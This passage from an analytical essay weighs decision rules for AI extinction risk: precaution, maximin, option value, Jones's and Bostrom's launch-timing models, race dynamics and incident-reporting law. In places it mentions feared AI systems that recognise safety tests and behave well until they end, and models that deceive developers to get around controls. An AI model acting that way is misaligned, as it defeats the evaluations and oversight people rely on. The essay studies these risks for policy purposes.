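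Alexander is a little unfair to Cowen, who never wrote that AI would be safe. Cowen supports alignment research and has funded some of it. His main point is that the calm of recent decades will end whatever we do about AI, so refusing to build it also leads to an unpredictable future. That is a good reason to compare the dangers of building AI with those of not building it, but it doesn't make either danger small. Cowen also expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, which seems inconsistent with his radical agnosticism. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen* points out that radical uncertainty ought to moderate both optimism and pessimism.

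Alexander makes his own mistake when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. By that rule, a person who knew nothing about AI would give a 50% chance to AI killing everyone, 50% to it leaving everyone alive but powerless, and 50% to it making everyone rich and free, which adds up to 150%. Knowing nothing about a question doesn't justify any particular probability, high or low, and Alexander's own estimate of 33% came from years of thinking about the question.

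### Doubt about a low estimate

Someone who has a specific argument that the risk is tiny still has to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard formula, in which X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the risk only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

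The effect is much bigger with AI because the arguments are less certain. A forecaster might have 90% confidence in an argument that puts the risk at one in a million, and put the risk at 10% if that argument is wrong. Their overall estimate would then be about 1%, nearly all of it from the chance that the argument is wrong. Refining the argument until it gave one in a billion would barely change that estimate.

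Ord and colleagues cite evidence of how often careful people make mistakes. Hospitals give patients the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying. Most such errors don't overturn a paper's conclusion. But an argument about superintelligence also depends on untested theories, so it can fail in more ways, and 10% looks like a modest allowance for error.

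Doubt also lowers very high estimates, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. If someone has 80% confidence in an argument that puts the risk at 95%, and would put it at 10% if the argument were wrong, the overall risk is 78%. Anyone who uses the formula to argue against complacency should also apply it to MIRI's near-certainty.

The formula can't be used to work out what the risk would be if the reassuring argument failed. If that risk were one in a thousand instead of 10%, the overall risk would fall from 1% to about 0.01%. A sceptic therefore needs more than one reason to defend a very low figure. If two independent arguments were each 90% likely to be sound, there would be a 1% chance that both failed, which would cut the overall risk from 1% to about 0.1%. The doubts about machines' motives and about rapid progress might combine like this, since the first could be right even if the second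 were wrong.

### Expected lives and Pascal's mugging

Even a small risk can matter a great deal when everyone's life is at stake. Gowers's figure of over eight million lives saved by mathematicians is an average. Work that cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points makes no difference in 999 cases out of 1,000 and saves everybody in the other. If the work instead removed a thousandth of a 1% risk, it would save only about 80,000 lives on average.

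Calculations like this can seem to justify any fear. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a huge reward. You are almost sure he's lying, but he can keep raising the reward until even a tiny chance that he's honest seems worth more than the wallet. In the same way, someone could try to block any project by claiming it might end the world.

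*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives the example of particle accelerators. Some scientists suggested that accelerators had a tiny chance of producing a "strangelet", which would collapse the Earth into a very dense ball. The American judge Richard Posner estimated that extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. At $600 trillion, a one in a million chance of a strangelet is an expected loss of $600 million, and perhaps governments should have banned accelerators.

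Price replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% in 2022, which was among the lowest group estimates, is about 1 in 260. These estimates may be unreliable, but unlike the mugger's claim, they don't depend on one stranger's word, because outsiders can study how AI systems behave and argue about what follows.

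Price's general rule is "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. He suggests commercial aviation's record of roughly one serious accident per ten million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. This works well as a rule for deciding what deserves attention, since investigating a danger takes little effort. It would fail as a rule for granting permission, because nobody can be 99.99999% sure of any argument about AI, including an argument that banning it would be safe.

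The mugging problem returns when someone has to choose a particular project. Even if the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the chance that one research grant prevents it may be tiny. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving everybody is worth eight lives on average, but nobody can tell it from a one-in-a-trillion chance. When the estimate for a project is very uncertain, Phillips-Robins recommends relying more on what similar efforts have achieved. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the evaluation. He wants officials to support such numbers with a plausible case in words.

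In Gowers's case, this means asking how a mathematical result would change what AI companies build. Tsimerman, who founded the institute that Gowers advises, readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more than mathematics, especially in the short term. He still wants mathematicians to help, which is reasonable if their results could change how companies build AI.

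### The precautionary principle

Governments often have to deal with dangers that nobody has proved. By the time scientists had established that asbestos causes lung disease, for example, it was too late to prevent a great deal of harm. The precautionary principle is meant to keep this from happening again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes many versions, from weak to strong.

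The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, which states that when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A strong version came from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry it out.

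Under the weak version, a government couldn't refuse to regulate AI just because the danger is unproven, but it could reject a particular rule that would cost too much. Under the strong version, a company would have to show that a new model was safe. Defenders of this version usually want safety shown to an agreed standard, not with absolute certainty. That standard might still be hard to meet, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests.

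The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but thinks the strong one forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that demands more testing of new medicines protects people from bad drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Even the expense of regulation can be dangerous, because it makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein describes a proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water that would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. By one disputed estimate, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the rule could have killed nearly 30 people a year.

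Philosophers have replied that Sunstein attacks an extreme version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, under which a version of the principle must not both recommend and forbid the same precaution. Suppose a version applies only to threats of human extinction, and someone proposes delaying a powerful AI system for a year. Beckstead and Ord's reasoning implies that the chance of human extinction from natural causes in that year is less than about 1 in 50,000. The delay would fail the test only if AI were needed urgently against another extinction threat, such as an engineered pandemic, which is possible but would have to be argued for.

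Steel also looked at supposed cases of excessive precaution. He found that governments had often imposed no rules, and that the rules they did impose were mostly mild and fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. This is some evidence that governments act too late more often than too early. It is weaker evidence about AI, because preventing an existential catastrophe might require rules much stricter than a warning label.

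In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein later proposed a narrower principle of his own, which is to take precautions against the worst case when it would be a catastrophe. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the catastrophe. Careful calculation could correct the mistakes behind the first two reasons, but the third is a reason to look for a method that doesn't use probabilities.

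### Maximin

The best-known method of this kind is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you choose the second, which looks much better if you know nothing about the probabilities.

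The rule gives bad advice in other cases. Suppose one option is worth either 7 or 6 and another is worth either 15 or 5. Maximin recommends the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore uses maximin only when four conditions hold, the first three of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
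- The people choosing care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that people can't accept.
- The threats are realistic.

AI arguably meets three of these conditions. The probabilities are in dispute, extinction is unacceptable, and the events of 2026 make it harder to call loss of control unrealistic. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because someone who expects AI to cure their child's disease cares a great deal about what AI could bring. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, says that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

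Defenders of maximin can answer that no gain makes up for extinction, so people should care little about the gains by comparison. But the same reasoning would forbid parents from driving their children to a party, since that carries a small chance of a death that no party could make up for. Parents drive anyway because they think the chance is small enough, and maximin isn't supposed to take probabilities into account.

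Past applications of maximin are also a reason to be careful with it. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops met his conditions, and the philosopher Jon Elster argued for applying maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look "badly out of date", though he still finds the general ideas useful. When probabilities are missing, he suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. For AI, the worst case is about as bad as possible, but the loss depends on the precaution. People would lose little if companies had to report accidents, while a permanent ban would give up nearly everything that advanced AI might provide.

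### Maximin and cost-benefit analysis

Tokson thinks AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. He argues that governments should regulate now instead of waiting for better estimates, because many experts see a substantial chance of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the probability. In 2024 he supported a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on companies developing the most advanced models.

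Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions that rest on beliefs reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. His objection is strong, since reasonable people disagree about many rules on medicines, buildings and pollution.

Maximin doesn't really support Tokson's conclusion, though. Human extinction was the worst outcome with or without the California bill, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. Phillips-Robins similarly argues that no pandemic policy removes the possibility of disaster, so maximin can't be used to choose between policies. Tokson's real argument is that regulation would make catastrophe less likely, which is a claim about probability even without a number attached. If that claim is true and regulation costs little, he doesn't need maximin.

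Phillips-Robins prefers cost-benefit analysis, in which officials estimate the chance and value of each outcome and compare the totals. He imagines a new heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives over ten years. Experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem, which might harm millions. Under maximin, officials would reject the drug. They could apply the rule only to threats that are plausible enough, but he thinks they would need probabilities to set a sensible threshold, and might as well use those probabilities in a cost-benefit analysis.

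He goes further and calls deep uncertainty an incoherent idea for policymakers. Following the economist Milton Friedman, he argues that people act as if they had probabilities whether or not they admit it. Someone who takes the New York subway must think an attack that day is very unlikely. A government that does nothing about AI is betting that acting would do more harm than good.

Sunstein has a good reply. One could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but nobody would use these to set policy. Choices show what someone is willing to bet, whether or not they have evidence for it. Phillips-Robins is right that a government can't avoid betting, but that doesn't make the probability implied by its bet trustworthy.

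In practice the two views are closer than they sound. Phillips-Robins accepts that the numbers can mislead when extreme events are more common than a normal bell curve would predict. For example, the largest monthly rise in American share prices between 1871 and 2021 was about 50%, but a bell curve fitted to the same data would predict a maximum of around 16%. Sunstein points out that total ignorance is rare. Officials who can't name a probability may still agree that it lies between 1% and 5%. They can then adopt a rule that would be worth having at both ends of that range without agreeing on a number. If the rule would be worth having only at the top end, they have a good reason to find out more.

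### Option value

In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, the philosopher Rupert Read argues that the case for precaution gets stronger as the future gets more uncertain. If climate models are unreliable, he says, the damage could be much greater than they predict as well as much smaller. His argument is about situations where the possible gain is small and the possible loss is unlimited. It fits AI less well, because the possible gain from AI is also enormous.

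Uncertainty about a probability doesn't raise the risk by itself. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 0% or 10% should put the overall chance at 5%, the same as someone who is sure it is 5%. But the first person could still learn which figure is right. In *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Richard Stewart similarly holds that uncertainty alone doesn't justify precaution, but that regulators should consider the value of getting more information before they allow a risky activity.

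Learning is particularly valuable before a choice that nobody can undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a decision-maker should give extra weight to reversible options if the outcomes are uncertain, more information may arrive later, and at least one option is irreversible. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. A government that leaves a rainforest standing can still cut it down next year, but it can't get the forest back afterward. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, and it exists even for someone with no special dislike of risk. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators pay to keep such options open when a harm is irreversible and they don't know how large or likely it is.

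Suppose a company has built a powerful AI system. Launching it gains 100 if the system is safe and loses 10,000 if it isn't, and there is a 1% chance that it isn't. The company could instead spend 10 to delay the launch and test the system. The test never flags a safe system, and the company launches unless the test flags the system.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 99 − 100 | −1 |
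| Never launch | | 0 |
| Delay, with a test that catches every unsafe system | 99 − 0 − 10 | 89 |
| Delay, with a test that catches half of them | 99 − 50 − 10 | 39 |
| Delay, with a test that catches none | 99 − 100 − 10 | −11 |

Launching now has an expected gain of 99 (a 99% chance of gaining 100) and an expected loss of 100 (a 1% chance of losing 10,000). This makes it slightly worse than never launching, even though the system is 99% likely to be safe. Delaying to run a test loses 10, but it reduces the expected loss of 100 by the share of unsafe systems the test catches. A useless test therefore only adds 10 to the loss. Delaying is better than giving up if the test catches more than 11% of unsafe systems, and a good test makes the project well worth pursuing.

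A delay can also be worthwhile without any test if the company uses it to make the system safer. If engineers cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, launching after the delay is worth 39.5. Outsiders could use the time to prepare defences that would make a disaster less damaging. But if nobody learns anything and nobody becomes safer, the company bears the loss from the delay and still runs the same risk.

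Real tests also raise false alarms. If the test that catches half of the unsafe systems also flags a fifth of the safe ones, and the company scraps everything it flags, the value of the delay falls from 39 to about 19. A more serious problem is that the systems people fear most might recognize the test and behave well until it's over, so a test that catches half of all unsafe systems might catch almost none of these.

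A loss of 10,000 is far too low for extinction if 100 stands for an ordinary commercial success. If the loss is 1,000,000 instead, delaying to test is better than giving up only if the test catches over 99% of unsafe systems. Higher stakes therefore strengthen the case against launching, but they don't make a short delay with a mediocre test any more adequate. A company that points to six months of testing still has to show that the tests would probably have found a problem if there was one.

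Launching immediately makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.99%. Two people who put it at 0.5% and 2% would disagree about launching now, but both would value a perfect test. By waiting for the test, the first would gain about 40 compared with launching now, and the second would gain 88 compared with giving up. People who can't agree on the risk may still agree to delay for better tests.

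The example assumes that no one else launches a similar system during the delay. If a rival would do so anyway, waiting removes much less of the danger. The example also assumes that the company can still choose afterwards. In a case study on artificially cooling the planet, published with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that some choices are hard to retreat from, but that doing nothing is also a decision. They write that not using a cooling technology is feasible and perhaps the default, whereas other dangerous technologies bring short-term benefits that give companies strong incentives to develop them. AI clearly gives companies such incentives.

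Option value can also be a reason for governments to wait before regulating. An American guideline in force until 2023 allowed agencies to defer a decision if they lacked data, but warned that delay has drawbacks too. Waiting makes sense if a bad rule would be hard to repeal and a missing one would be easy to add later. With AI, the reverse is often true. A legislature can repeal a requirement to test models, though it may take years, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public or undo a permanent loss of control. The case for regulating early is weaker for rules whose effects would take a long time to reverse, such as a ban that causes laboratories to close and researchers to scatter.

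## What does caution cost, and when is it a mistake?

Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, most of them from disease and old age. If advanced AI would eventually cure most of what kills them, a one-year delay means roughly one more year of these deaths. Nobody could identify the people who died because of the delay, so politicians can easily ignore them.

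Delay also keeps people poor for longer if AI would have made their countries richer. It leaves them exposed for longer to wars and engineered pandemics that an aligned superintelligence might help prevent. Sunstein's complaint that precautions carry their own risks therefore applies fully to AI.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. He starts from what Americans already pay to avoid dying. Their choices suggest that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

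Suppose each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction, and suppose people value their lives at six times their consumption. Another year of use then gains 10% of consumption against an expected loss equal to 6%, so the risk is worth taking. If the chance of extinction is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12%, and people should shut the AI down at once. A small disagreement about the danger can therefore reverse the answer.

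As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop risking their lives for more money. That point depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. If γ is 2 or 3, well-being approaches a ceiling as income grows.

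At a 1% yearly risk and a γ of 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a γ of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

Jones then considers a single gamble in which either AI kills everyone immediately or everyone survives and enjoys its benefits from then on. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting for each of three possible benefits.

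| γ | Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | Unlimited income at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The second row shows why longer lives change the answer more than higher income does. With a γ of 2, an average American's well-being today is 6 on Jones's scale, and the ceiling is 7. Even unlimited income would add only one point, and people would get part of that from ordinary growth anyway. Jones (2025) illustrates this in slides from a later talk by noting that we don't need a fourth flat-screen TV. The ceiling doesn't limit the value of a second century of life. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and Jones describes this gain as being "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since it makes little difference to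 the person who dies whether cancer or AI was the cause.

This is a strong argument against the view that no benefit could justify a 1% risk, but a much weaker one for going ahead now. Jones compares AI with a world in which the death rate never falls, so he credits AI with all future progress in medicine. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and admits that many people would disagree and set a lower limit on acceptable risk. His model only compares using AI with never using it, though he notes that it may be better to wait while safety research can still lower the risk. Houlden's extension of *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) allows for a pause, and after correcting an error in the code, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

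Putting a high value on life also favours spending on safety. By the usual American figures, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the danger makes sense in most of the cases it considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

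### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom spent much of his career warning about extinction, but in a 2026 paper he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, which is more than 40. If it added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would be 33%.

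People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is:

t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if people launch today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. The formula gives these delays:

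| Risk today | Safety work cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

People should keep waiting to launch as long as another year of safety work saves more life than is lost to deaths during that year. Waiting is usually pointless if safety work makes very slow progress, and the wait is short if progress is very fast. Launching can be the best choice even when the risk is high. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when there is still a 19% chance of killing everyone.

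Bostrom varies his assumptions. Valuing the distant future less usually lengthens the best delay, though it can shorten it if life after the launch would be much better than life now. Valuing a thousandth year of life less than a fiftieth also favours waiting. In the most useful variation, safety work speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. The best pause then comes between building the system and releasing it, and often lasts months or a few years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also shows that choosing the launch date based on test results is better than fixing it in advance, which fits the earlier example of a company that delays to test its system.

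His point about who is harmed by waiting deserves more attention. A healthy 30-year-old in a rich country can wait 20 years for a safer launch, but someone who is dying can't, and someone very poor has less to lose if an early launch goes wrong. Jones's model similarly implies that poor people should be more willing to accept the risk. A policy made by healthy, well-off people may therefore be more cautious than poor or sick people would choose.

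### Replies to Bostrom

Many critics object that Bostrom's choice of whose interests to count settles the answer in advance. If extinction is bad only because it cuts short the lives of people alive today, a chance of living 1,400 more years will outweigh almost any risk of it. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adapted the formula for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and found that the results were very sensitive to this change. Bostrom answered that he doesn't think counting only people alive today is the whole of morality, and that he was working out what follows from one part of it. That is legitimate, but a government would be making a serious mistake if it used his numbers without considering the other parts.

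People alive today also want things that a count of life-years leaves out. Jan Kulveit objected that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people care about their parents as well as their children, which favours an earlier launch. His reply addresses the point about children but not the one about the world ending.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he thinks most people would reject the gamble if asked. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery comparison makes this omission stand out, since a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are.

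Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of people who die at the launch. Under the simple model, a launch that killed 97% of humanity would then be acceptable if the remaining 3% lived for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Nobody should accept that trade, so a rise in average life expectancy isn't enough to make a launch acceptable. This is why Bostrom goes on to consider how the gains and losses fall on different people.

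The model also leaves out outcomes that may be worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Other commenters asked how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress on ageing would be a reason to wait longer, but he only tests what would happen if death rates fell and doesn't estimate how likely that is.

The formula also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 1 in 40 people (2.5%) die each year, because people have 40 years left on average. In fact, about 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, because most people are decades away from the ages at which death is common. A delay of a year or two would therefore mean less than a third as many deaths as the formula implies. If the lower rate continued, and safety work cut the risk by 10% a year, the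 best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to about 6%, not 19%. So even on Bostrom's own terms, people should wait considerably longer than his table suggests.

### Handing the lead to someone less careful

Jones and Bostrom mostly write as if humanity made one decision together. But if one company or country holds back, a rival may launch first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this as a race between two sides. The winner gets nearly everything, but both sides suffer if the winner's AI is misaligned.

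Suppose a launch costs 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe. If the system is safe, the side that launches first gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If there is a disaster, each side loses 1,000. The side that launches first can expect 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. The other side faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize, so it can expect −200, which is 70 worse than launching first.

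Making the disaster ten times worse lowers the two figures to −1,930 and −2,000, and the difference is still 70. The harm from the disaster cancels out because both sides suffer it whoever launches. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases where each side launches despite expecting a loss, and this region grows as the potential disaster gets worse. Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that doesn't strike first can hope to avoid the war altogether. The more destructive the war would be, the more reason that country has to hold back.

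The race gets worse when each side believes it is the more careful one. If each thinks its own system is 80% safe and its rival's only 70%, each expects a payoff of −300 from coming second, and the advantage of going first grows from 70 to 170. Tan calls the extra 100 the "saviour premium". It increases with the size of the disaster, so the people who fear AI most can have the strongest reason to race. He notes that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all defended their companies' work in roughly this way, though they can't all be right that their own company is the safest.

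The weak point is the figure of −200, which depends on the rival launching. If both sides hold back, each gets 0, which is much better than −130, so a side that trusts its rival to wait should wait too. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation can last if the expected harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first. He replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, while he assumes the opponent is already speeding up. The distinction is fair, but it means Tan assumes the distrust that drives the race. His model describes well what happens once trust is gone, but it gives little reason to believe that nobody could restore it.

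The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything matters just as much. Coming second would be far less frightening if a company could still catch up within months and do good business. Companies do sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while its competitors kept working.

Tan suggests several ways to change the outcome:

- **A deposit:** A company would have to post money before launching and would lose it if it launched without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice what a disaster costs each side, or 2,000 in the example. Nobody could post that much against human extinction, but Tan argues that a smaller deposit would still help.
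- **Sharing the prize:** If the loser received about 49% of the winner's gains in this example, neither side would launch before it was good for both of them together.
- **Verification:** Inspections can reassure each side that the other is years away from launching. Near the end they can backfire, because a side that learns it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race by itself. It would convince both sides that the danger is greater, but that danger cancels out when each decides whether to race, and the saviour premium might even make them hurry. A disaster would help if it led governments to require deposits or share the gains, or made it easier to reach agreements like those the United States and China are discussing.

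### Power for those who enforce restraint

A pause on AI development that applies to everyone needs an enforcer strong enough to impose it. Bostrom warns that the powers needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. In the worst case, a regime set up to prevent an existential catastrophe would itself become one, because nobody could ever remove it.

This danger depends on what enforcers have to watch. Inspectors can check whether a country's largest AI data centres are idle without reading anyone's email. But hardware and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, and Bostrom considers the possibility that people could eventually build dangerous systems on consumer computers. Enforcing a ban would then require far more intrusive surveillance, and might be impossible. Better hardware and algorithms could also cause a sudden leap in AI when the pause ended.

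Pausing companies but exempting national security agencies creates another danger. Research may move into secret military projects with less public oversight, where a small group could use AI to seize power. An international ban without such exemptions would avoid this problem, but it would leave nowhere for research to continue, so an unnecessary ban might last indefinitely. Bostrom prefers that a leading company pause and give up some of its lead. This kind of pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but it may be very short, since he thinks any lead is now only a few months.

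Much milder rules can concentrate power too. Companies may capture their regulators, and RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that limits on publishing models could leave a few laboratories in control of the technology. This should concern people who worry about gradual disempowerment. But having no rules wouldn't necessarily spread power more widely. If Tan is right about the size of the prize, the winner of an unregulated race could end up with more power than any regulator.

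### The asymmetry of costs

A common argument for precaution is that preparing too early wastes some money, whereas preparing too late could be disastrous. The RAND report calls this the "asymmetry of costs" and warns that, taken to extremes, it can justify almost any amount of spending. The argument also leaves out losses that nobody can see, such as research that never happens or defensive tools that nobody is allowed to build.

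By Jones's figures, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Avoiding a 0.001% risk would then be worth $100 per person, or about $34 billion for the United States. Nobody could tell a programme that cut the risk by that much from one that did nothing, so anyone could ask for $34 billion and cite human extinction as the reason.

The RAND report doesn't reject the argument altogether, since it uses the same reasoning to say that being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be much worse than building the means to test for it sooner than necessary. Testing, though, is fairly cheap and is useful whether very powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The asymmetry is a good reason to fund protection of that kind, but not to adopt an expensive measure whose supporters can't explain how it would reduce the danger.

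### When a precaution would be a mistake

Delaying AI development can be a mistake, because a company's existing systems can still cause harm during a pause. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an extra month of research is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from later development by more than the risk it adds in the meantime. Suppose existing systems carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month, and the remaining development carries a 10% chance. A month's research must then cut that 10% by more than 0.1 percentage points. It may have to cut the risk further if the company will resume with more computing power and move faster than before.

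Restraint can also be a mistake when it changes only which company launches a system. If a careful company's system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 6% chance, stepping aside triples the risk unless the rival also stops. But every company has a reason to believe it is the careful one, so this excuse for launching deserves little weight unless outsiders have compared the two companies' safety work and agree about which is more careful.

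Some precautions restrict the wrong systems. A rule that keeps hospitals from using software that reads scans would lead to avoidable deaths, and such software is very unlikely to take control from people. The case for delaying a system that could escape human control doesn't apply to every product that uses AI.

A pause can also come too early. If researchers don't yet have anything useful to study, it may accomplish little and leave people less willing to pause again when it would help. But waiting for the perfect moment is dangerous when even METR and Anthropic can't say for certain whether Anthropic has crossed its own warning threshold. An early pause is easier to defend if it is short and has a specific purpose, such as finishing a test.

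A permanent ban would be a mistake if people could make superintelligence safe enough. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want someone to build it eventually, after a very long delay. If the risk fell below 1.9%, going ahead would be the better choice in every row of Jones's table. People who give great weight to future generations might want the risk to be much lower, but they too would lose something if a ban outlasted the danger. Anyone proposing a ban should therefore say what evidence would justify lifting it and who could make that decision.

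## What would a precautionary AI policy consist of?

A precautionary policy can start with measures that impose little burden and are easy to undo, such as a duty to report accidents, and reserve drastic ones, such as a worldwide ban on superintelligence, until there is stronger evidence for them. As of December 2026, the law mostly covers the less burdensome measures. Some AI companies have promised to do more, including slowing down, but little stops them from changing their minds.

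### Research, reporting and resilience

Safety research could make AI systems less likely to go wrong and would improve the evidence about the danger. If the risk proves small, governments will have spent some money and probably gained more reliable software. Nearly everyone in the debate supports safety research, although MIRI expects alignment research to come too late.

Incident reporting lets one company learn from another's accident. A deadline could also prevent delays like OpenAI's in telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and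 since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't.

SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, though it also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so a company's lawyers could argue that the law didn't require a report. Extending the requirement to serious near-misses would create some paperwork and embarrassment for companies.

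SB 53 also forbids companies from punishing staff who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job includes assessing or handling such risks. The law adds no protection for an engineer who discovers a problem by chance. Wider protection would lead to some mistaken accusations and leaks, but people like Kokotajlo would not have to risk $2 million to speak freely.

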